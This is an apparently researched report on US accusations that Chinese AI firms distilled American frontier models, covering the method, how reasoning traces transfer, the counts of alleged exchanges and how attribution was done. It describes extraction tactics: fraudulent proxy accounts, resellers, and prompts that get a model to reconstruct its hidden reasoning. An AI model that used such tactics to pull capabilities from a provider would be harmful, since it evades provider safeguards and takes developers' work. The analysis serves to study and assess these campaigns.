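# Foreign developers' use of frontier AI models' outputs and reasoning, and its effect on the AI race

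## What can leak from a model, and why it is disputed

A developer that sells access to an AI model also gives its customers material for training another one. A competitor that collects enough of the model's answers can use them as examples to train its own model. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. Since January 2025, US companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) in bulk and without permission. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the firms build their models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry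 of Commerce replied a day later that the accusations were groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Almost no one in the dispute objects to distillation itself. *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, from Intelligence Community News, notes that the US agencies conceded it is a legitimate and useful research technique. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, praised it as a way to make smaller, more efficient models before condemning its "large-scale, covert" use against US firms. China's position is also a little awkward. In an earlier statement about the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the Commerce Ministry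 denied that Chinese firms had distilled US models while calling the practice widespread in both countries, as Georgetown University's research centre CSET pointed out in its introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Most providers of closed models forbid competitors to do it, however, as Liu (2026) explained in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. The subject here is whether a developer gained anything from distillation, which is separate from whether it broke a contract. "Leakage" therefore means the transfer of a developer's capabilities to a competitor through the outputs or reasoning of the developer's model, whether or not the developer's terms forbid it.

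### How a reasoning model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It generates text by picking a token according to those probabilities, appending it and repeating the process. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how the model computes those probabilities, and training adjusts them.

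In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This stage gives the model its basic capabilities and needs a great deal of computing power.

The next stage is fine-tuning on examples, which uses the same arithmetic on a much smaller collection of demonstrations, such as a question with a good reply or a programming task with the commands that solve it. People or another model can write these demonstrations. This is the most obvious stage at which to use a competitor's outputs, because saved answers already have the right format.

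The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check (a known answer or a suite of software tests) marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the successful attempts. This requires problems, reliable checks, computing power and a model good enough to succeed now and then, but no teacher model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the model o1, OpenAI credited this kind of training with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first fails. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent, with one attempt per problem. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the comparison does not show how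 much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Leakage matters most in post-training, the name developers give to everything after pretraining. A rival that saves a model's answers still needs a pretrained model to train on them. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation are likely to hinder post-training, and therefore some Chinese labs' intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing power hinder the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The US imposed such limits in November 2026, extending its export controls, which here means US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

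### What a rival might obtain

An output is anything a model returns to a user. The simplest kind is the final answer, such as a solution, a block of code, or the record of actions an AI agent took to finish a job. Companies measure alleged distillation by the number of exchanges, each a request and its response.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. For a hard problem, it can be many times longer than the answer, and it includes false starts and checks as well as the steps that worked. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls this kind of reasoning the prize because it is the most expensive capability to build. Many developers hide the trace and return only a model-written summary, which may give the general approach but omits most of the working.

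Grades are a less familiar kind of output. A rival can send its own model's answer and a marking scheme to a stronger model and ask for a score. The scores can then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning on work that no automatic check can mark, such as essays or advice. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, alleged that the Chinese firm DeepSeek requested such scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Training on grades counts as distillation under the definition above because a grade is an output.

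A rival would learn more from token probabilities than from text, as the next part explains. Commercial interfaces have provided, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at each position.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model, retrain it and read any probability it computes. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. To get a closed model's weights, a rival would have to break in or recruit an insider. Research secrets, such as how a developer filters its data or sets up its reinforcement learning, leak mostly through employees and documents, and a model's answers reveal little about them.

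This discussion covers only what can be obtained through requests to a model and its responses, not the theft of weights or research secrets. It includes the use of false accounts and of prompts that extract a hidden reasoning trace, because the capability is still obtained from the model's replies.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used the classic form of distillation to compress a large model, or a group of models, into one small enough to deploy cheaply, not to copy a rival's model. The probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information about how it generalises. For example, an image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. They therefore trained the small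 model, called the student, to match the full set of probabilities from the large model, called the teacher, and not only its top answer.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote this out for text. Let q(k) be the teacher's probability that the next token is k, and p(k) the student's. At each position the student minimises

L(match) = − Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over every token k in the vocabulary.

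This quantity, the cross-entropy, is at its lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A customer of a commercial model cannot compute it, because the full list of q(k) stays on the owner's servers. What the customer has is text that the teacher generated. The form of distillation available through such an interface is to make that text as probable as possible under the student:

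L(text) = − log p(teacher's text | question) = − Σ log p(each token | question and the tokens before it).

This is the same calculation as fine-tuning on human demonstrations, with the teacher's text in their place.

This example uses the question "What is 17 × 6?" and assumes, for simplicity, that a whole number is one token and that only three answers are possible. The right answer is 102. Forgetting a carried ten gives 92, and running the digits of the question together gives 176. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns show the push on the student's score for each answer, which is the target probability minus the student's current probability.

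| Answer | Teacher | Student | Push when matching probabilities | Push when training on the text "102" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.90 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| 92 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.25 |
| 176 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

When the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, the loss is −(0.90 log 0.50 + 0.09 log 0.25 + 0.01 log 0.25), or about 0.76 in natural logarithms, and it falls to about 0.36 once the student matches the teacher. The student also learns that 92 is a more likely mistake than 176. Training on only the text "102" gives a loss of −log 0.50, about 0.69, and treats the two wrong answers alike. Hinton and colleagues added a "temperature" T, which divides the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. At T = 2 the teacher's probabilities become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the wrong answers count more in the student's training.

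However, the rival loses less information than it seems to. Suppose it asks the question a hundred times and the teacher returns 102 ninety times, 92 nine times and 176 once. The average text loss over those replies is again 0.76, and the average push on each answer equals the one in the matching column. Kim and Rush note that, in general, the expected loss on text sampled from the teacher is the cross-entropy with the teacher's distribution over whole sequences. A rival can therefore make up for missing probabilities by collecting more replies, which is one reason the number of exchanges matters. In Kim and Rush's translation experiments, the student trained on the teacher's single most probable output, or an approximation to it, and did at least as well as one that matched probabilities word by word. The rival can also store the text and keep using it after the teacher's owner closes the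 account.

Suppose the teacher now returns its reasoning: "10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. 60 + 42 = 102." Suppose also that the student would have written the first step with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.5 given the first, and the last with probability 0.9 given the first two. The loss is −log(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9), about 2.41, and 1.61 of that comes from the first step. Training therefore mostly teaches the student to split 17 into 10 and 7, which is the part it did not know how to do. The answer "102" alone doesn't show that split. A summary such as "I split the multiplication into two parts" names the method but leaves the student to work out the steps.

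### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it withheld the raw reasoning traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. The main reason it gave in its post was safety. A trace might let the company see whether a model was, for example, manipulating a user, but only if the model could write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to make its traces comply with company policies. It also did not want to show users traces that might break those policies. The company said it had considered "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

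OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. The developer and blogger Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean stopping other companies from training on reasoning work that OpenAI had paid for, which seems the best reading. If so, hiding the trace was partly an anti-distillation measure, that is, a change to a model's outputs meant to make them less useful for training a rival. It also made the model less transparent to customers. Developers building on o1 did not get even the summary, although OpenAI billed them for every token of the hidden reasoning, as Asimov's Addendum complained in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

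Hiding the trace never fully protected the reasoning, partly by design. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding it had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer, which helps customers but also competitors who save the answers. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, raised the possibility that o1's visible step-by-step responses were enough to help train a rival reasoning model. According to The Next Web, the US agencies described a way around hidden traces two years after OpenAI's decision. Once the model has answered, the user prompts it to make up an account of how it got there. The 2024 decision is good evidence that, before the public accusations began, a leading developer thought its traces were worth something to competitors, but experiments are needed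 to show how much.

### The argument in five steps

The claim that leakage alters the AI race is really a chain of claims, and people who make it tend to run several together. Taken apart, it goes like this:

1. Rivals obtain outputs from frontier models at scale.
2. Training on those outputs transfers capability to the rival's model.
3. The rival could not get the same capability as quickly from public data, published methods and its own research.
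4. The rival's lag therefore shrinks, the lag being the months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it.
5. A shorter lag changes how the leaders and followers run the race.

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes Anthropic as saying that competitors can "acquire powerful capabilities from other labs in a fraction of the time". Anthropic is claiming both that capabilities transfer and that developing them independently is much slower, and the two claims need different evidence. A laboratory experiment with a teacher model and a student model can show that capabilities transfer, but not what DeepSeek or Moonshot would have managed with the same engineers and chips and no access to Claude.

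Distillation may transfer only some of a model's capabilities. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign firms release models that "appear to match" US capabilities at a fraction of the cost. A model that appears to match on popular tests may still fall short elsewhere. The Straits Times says more firmly that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

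Sceptics can most easily dispute how much leakage helps rivals beyond what they could do unaided. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture, VOA reported. Outsiders cannot verify this, but a sceptic's case does not require it to be wholly true. A sceptic could accept that Chinese firms collected millions of exchanges and learned from them, but argue that they would have reached the same level a few weeks later anyway. The dispute is then about leakage's counterfactual contribution, meaning how much longer a follower's lag would be without it. If a follower trails by six months and would otherwise trail by eight, the contribution is two months, regardless of how many exchanges it collected.

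Two months might matter because even a small gain could compound. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of US models they distil, just as AI may be starting to speed up AI research itself (CNAS (2026)). If gains don't compound, the two months matter only if the leader would have used them, for example to test a model for longer before releasing it, or if someone on the follower's side can do something important with the capability two months sooner.

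## How much has been taken, and how good the evidence is

Rivals are said to obtain outputs from frontier models at scale. The public evidence for this starts in January 2025 and consists largely of accusations, first from the companies that own the models and later from the US government. Anthropic is the only accuser to have published the number of exchanges it attributes to the Chinese developers it named, so estimates of the scale depend mostly on one company's interpretation of its own logs.

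### From suspicion to published counts

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's and seemed to have cost far less to build. OpenAI soon said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and that it had investigated DeepSeek among others, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Later summaries differ on how much OpenAI claimed. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that OpenAI said only that DeepSeek may have used its data. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT.

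Others relied on circumstantial evidence. The House Select Committee on the CCP found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* reaches a similar judgement from incentives, because a developer without a strong teacher model has to pay people to judge its model's replies to realistic prompts. This is evidence of little more than a motive. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1, but that description alone does not identify OpenAI as the source.

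OpenAI made a fuller accusation in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. The company said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work to train R1's successor and had found new, disguised ways around OpenAI's defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). FDD reported that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had used intermediaries and unauthorised resellers. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity to China and a little to Russia. None of these accounts gives the number of exchanges. Also on 12 February, Google's threat intelligence group reported similar attempts against its Gemini models, as Just Security noted.

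Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. It described near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic also said it found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The switch is weaker evidence than the prompts, because any keen customer might do the same.

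On 23 April, Kratsios sent federal agency heads a White House memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", Axios reported. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the actors as breaking into American networks. However, the memo's wording, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, describes the use of tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and of prompts that get around a model's restrictions, which extracts information through the model's replies rather than by stealing files. A State Department cable then told US diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. According to TechRadar, it mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February.

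In a letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba is the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* noted that this would be far larger than the earlier campaigns "if confirmed". In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, according to Axios.

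### The agencies' advisory of 8 September

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu, which makes the GLM models) had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies gave only rough figures for individual companies. For example, they said Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

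The agencies were much more specific about which models each company had used and for what. They alleged that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve its Step 4 model's coding and its ability to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They said Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 for skills including software engineering and customer-service dialogue.

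The agencies' dates are inconsistent with their list of models, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. They dated DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3, its general-purpose model, to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the twelve models they say it used include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Of the listed models, only those in the GPT-4 family were available before R1 came out in January 2025, so the others could have contributed only to later versions. The advisory is therefore weaker evidence about the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous, than about those versions.

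The entry for Moonshot has problems too. It lists GPT-oss-20b as a source, but that is an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can use without a false account. The agencies also said that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which said that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. The report says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up, but its account of Moonshot names only Opus, the tier below Fable. The agencies may know something about Moonshot that Anthropic did not publish, but Anthropic's report does not corroborate their claim that Moonshot used data from Fable.

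The agencies also inferred too much from volume. They wrote that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the core of these companies' development. But a company can collect a lot of material and still owe most of its model's ability to pretraining and its own reinforcement learning. To support their claim, the agencies would need evidence about how the models were trained.

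They were more careful about the Chinese state, which they said was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web rightly pointed out that being aware of the campaigns doesn't mean directing them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* turned the claim of awareness into one of tacit encouragement, which is stronger.

### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic said in its September report that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since its February post, and that it attributed the campaigns to those labs with high confidence. Two of the seven, Xiaomi (which makes the MiMo models) and SenseTime, were not in the agencies' advisory. The table combines Anthropic's three disclosures with the agencies' claim about StepFun, the only company in the advisory that Anthropic did not name.

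| Company | Period | Exchanges | Alleged target | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to political questions | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Anthropic, February |
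| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, June |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 (overlaps the row above) | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, replies to Moonshot's own customers | Anthropic, September |
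| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces of Opus, replies to coding requests | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces of Opus 4.8, cybersecurity skills | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Replies to its own users' conversations and coding sessions | Anthropic, September |
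| SenseTime | Not given | No count | Other users' exchanges with Claude, bought from data vendors | Anthropic, September |
| MiniMax | Not given | No count | Users' exchanges with Claude and OpenAI models, through a resale service it allegedly owned | Anthropic, September |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No count | Coding and agentic functions | US agencies, September |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them counts some exchanges twice. The June letter covered the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, and the September report covered the 92 days from 1 May to 31 July, so 36 days fall in both. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly, about 23 million of them took place in those 36 days. That leaves about 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day up to 5 June. On this assumption, the whole campaign from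 22 April comes to about 157 million exchanges, rather than the 180 million reached by adding the two figures.

Alibaba's daily traffic would then have more than tripled after Anthropic's letter. This is plausible, since Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day and said that Alibaba quickly moved to a second group of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic may also have recognised more of the May traffic as Alibaba's after it wrote the letter. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. The letter mentioned nearly 25,000 accounts, while the September report describes a first group of nearly 5,000 and gives no size for the second. It attributes the peak to more than 3,500 accounts.

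The February and September figures add up to about 206 million exchanges, almost three quarters of them from Alibaba. The companies' totals are a poor guide to which collected most, because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's total is larger than DeepSeek's, but Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day over three months, while DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day over 14 days. Anthropic may also have chosen a busy fortnight for DeepSeek. The figures also don't show how fast the practice grew. DeepSeek's July count is about 80 times its February count, but the February count has no dates, and Anthropic had strengthened its detection in the meantime.

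### What Chinese developers have written themselves

The best evidence not supplied by the accusers comes from Chinese records. In November 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that training on American models' output has spread from research into industry. Chinese companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice was attractive because a team could keep the answer to one expensive query and reuse it for training.

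The papers describe the work in enough detail to make clear that it was distillation. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, in order to train a smaller model.

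These people had no motive to exaggerate their dependence on American models. The Shanghai researchers even warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The papers show that the practice was routine and open, but they concern modest projects, mostly with small student models and with teachers that were not the newest. They do not cover secret collection for a flagship such as Kimi K3. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, and a policy package that eight agencies issued in January supports it for industrial uses, but none of the documents contains an instruction to distil American models.

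### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry responded to the advisory by calling the accusations groundless and the technique neutral. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called them a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web. In the press reports, both the ministry and Liu rejected the accusations as a whole but did not dispute particular accounts, dates or figures.

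In private, Chinese officials conceded slightly more. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. Several people described the American warning to Reuters, but the account of the Chinese response comes from a single US official. Another of Reuters' sources said that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection for training begins. Developers would have had less reason to ask if they thought the accusations were invented, although companies facing possible US sanctions might want guidance whatever they had done.

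None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment, and Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3, but that is not the same as denying that it collected Claude's outputs.

Evidence supports the Chinese government's claim that distillation is common. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, Engadget reported. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate development methods with unauthorised data collection, and argued for targeted legal and commercial remedies, according to Caixin Global. Meta highlighted its use of distillation when it released an open-weight model,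 Muse Glimmer, in August. Anthropic does not dispute any of this, and defines illicit distillation by its scale, secrecy and lack of permission rather than by the training method.

No court has tested the claims in a lawsuit, where the accused could demand the logs and question the people who interpreted them. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law defines distillation in a way they could sue on.

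### How Anthropic traced the traffic

Attribution means connecting an account under a false name to a real company. In February Anthropic said it had done this by comparing the accounts' network addresses, their infrastructure and the technical data sent with each request, and in some cases by checking with other companies that had seen the same actors. The strength of the evidence varies by company. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on request data and infrastructure and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. Links to individual employees are strong evidence, more so than the match in timing, which Anthropic offered only as confirmation.

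Resellers make mistakes more likely because they serve many customers. Anthropic described one network that mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. In September it reported that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic presented this as proof that the labs share resellers, but it did not explain how it had divided the shared accounts' traffic, which is a reason to treat each company's figure as approximate. Attributing one Chinese lab's requests to another would not change the total, but counting ordinary customers' requests as distillation would inflate it.

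No one other than the accusers has published a check of these attributions. Anthropic did not name the industry partners that it said had corroborated some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have all made similar complaints, have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without explaining how the agencies know. Caixin also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation. Agreement between the government and the companies therefore adds less confidence than agreement between independent sources would. Reuters attributed the figures to Anthropic and did not vouch for them in its article on the September report, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

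Anthropic also has reasons to want people to believe it. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it supports US limits on chip sales to China. Some people took Chinese progress as proof that those limits had failed, but Anthropic argued in February that the progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In June it asked Congress to close loopholes in the limits and penalise the Chinese labs. Its opponents in the Nvidia letter have their own interests, since Nvidia sells the chips and Meta publishes open-weight models. Critics also point to the copyright lawsuits against Anthropic, including a claim by music publishers for over $3 billion, which Anthropic is contesting. The lawsuits make its complaint look less principled, but they don't affect the evidence about who sent the requests.

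Anthropic has an interest in how this evidence is read, but its account can still be accurate, and parts of it are embarrassing for the company. By its own figures, most of Alibaba's exchanges came after Anthropic had reported the campaign to the Senate, a detail it would be unlikely to invent. Its interests are more likely to have affected which cases and periods it chose, and its readiness to call all of the traffic an attack, than to have led it to make up the traffic. There is good evidence that Chinese developers obtained outputs from frontier models at scale, but not for the exact figures for each company.

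### From exchanges to training data

The number of exchanges can be very different from the number of useful training examples. An AI agent fixing a program may send a new request after every file it reads and every test it runs. If the average job took fifty requests (an invented figure), Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million jobs.

Many of the exchanges also served purposes other than training a model. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. It said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days and saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Claude's answers therefore served Moonshot's customers as well as supplying training material. Most of the roughly 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were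 used to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build the software it uses to develop models, and the agencies said that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for internal programming. Such help may speed up a rival's research even if no model is trained on the outputs.

In other respects the counts are too low. They leave out whatever MiniMax collected through its resale service. They also leave out the transcripts that SenseTime allegedly bought, because other people made the original requests. And they cover only Claude, although the agencies said the same companies also used GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

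Anthropic said that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning traces into training examples and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. In some cases, Anthropic could have learned how developers used Claude's outputs from their requests. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and run its training jobs. But Anthropic didn't say how many traces remained after filtering or what share of any model's training data they made up, and only the Chinese developers have those figures.

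The missing figures matter less if a student model needs few examples. The Shanghai researchers trained a large Qwen model on 10,750. DeepSeek allegedly collected more than a thousand times as many exchanges in a fortnight in July, so it could have discarded 99% of them and still had over ten times as many as the researchers used. Anthropic said its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, but its report included no experimental results. If the finding is right, even a tenfold error in Anthropic's counts would make little difference to what the Chinese developers could have learned from Claude.

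## What a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

A rival gains little by collecting a teacher's outputs unless training on them makes its own model more capable, and in 2023 the evidence suggested that it mostly didn't. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models fine-tuned on the replies of stronger closed models such as ChatGPT. The students picked up the teacher's style and persona and followed instructions better, but their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving improved much less. Crowd workers paid to rate answers online had trouble telling the imitations from the originals despite clear differences, so anyone who judged a student by chatting with it could easily overrate it.

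The researchers concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful base model (a model that has been through pretraining only), because imitation didn't make up for a weak base model. They also concluded that if two companies had equally good base models, one could cheaply copy the other's behaviour without paying people to write examples. The second conclusion fits the present dispute better, since the accused Chinese developers pretrain large models of their own.

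The negative finding is out of date for mathematics and coding. It predates OpenAI's o1. At the time, ChatGPT's replies contained no long reasoning traces, and the students were versions of LLaMA, an early open-weight model from Meta. Later students trained in the same way, but on text that contained much more of the teacher's reasoning.

### What reasoning traces changed

In an early example, the Open-o1 project published a set of responses with long written-out reasoning. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, the project found that training Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B on these responses improved their scores on reasoning benchmarks as well as their style.

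In *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers reported fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-72B on o1 outputs. Within ten weeks of o1-preview's release, their model beat it on AIME, the mathematics exam OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1's ability. They used only tens of thousands of examples and, in their words, "minimal technical complexity". OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so the researchers prompted the model to expand the summary it showed into a fuller account, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* explains. Training on this reconstruction was enough to produce the AIME result.

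The student beat o1-preview on AIME, but it did not overtake its teacher, o1-mini, a smaller model that also beat o1-preview on that exam. AIME is a single, narrow test, and o1-preview dates from September 2024. Still, the result is good evidence that a summary and some prompting could transfer a lot of mathematical skill to a capable base model.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a larger experiment, with its own R1 as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open-weight models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. Four were Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two were Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Each student went through the examples two or three times, updating its weights after every 64 examples, for a total of 25,000 to 37,500 updates. The examples could be up to 32,768 tokens long, enough for a long reasoning trace and an answer.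 DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these students. Even so, the two largest outperformed o1-mini on mathematical and coding tasks, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

DeepSeek also tried running reinforcement learning directly on smaller models, without training them on a teacher's outputs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the distilled students did better. For a developer with a modest model and a limited budget, distilling a stronger model was therefore more promising than relying on reinforcement learning alone.

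The experiment is weaker evidence of what a company such as Moonshot or Alibaba could gain from a closed model's outputs. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had the original reasoning traces and could produce and filter as many as it liked, whereas a customer of a closed model has only what the provider returns. The students were also small compared with a flagship model. R1 itself, the strongest model in the experiment, learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and a rival's flagship is more like R1 than like R1's students.

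### The trace and the answer

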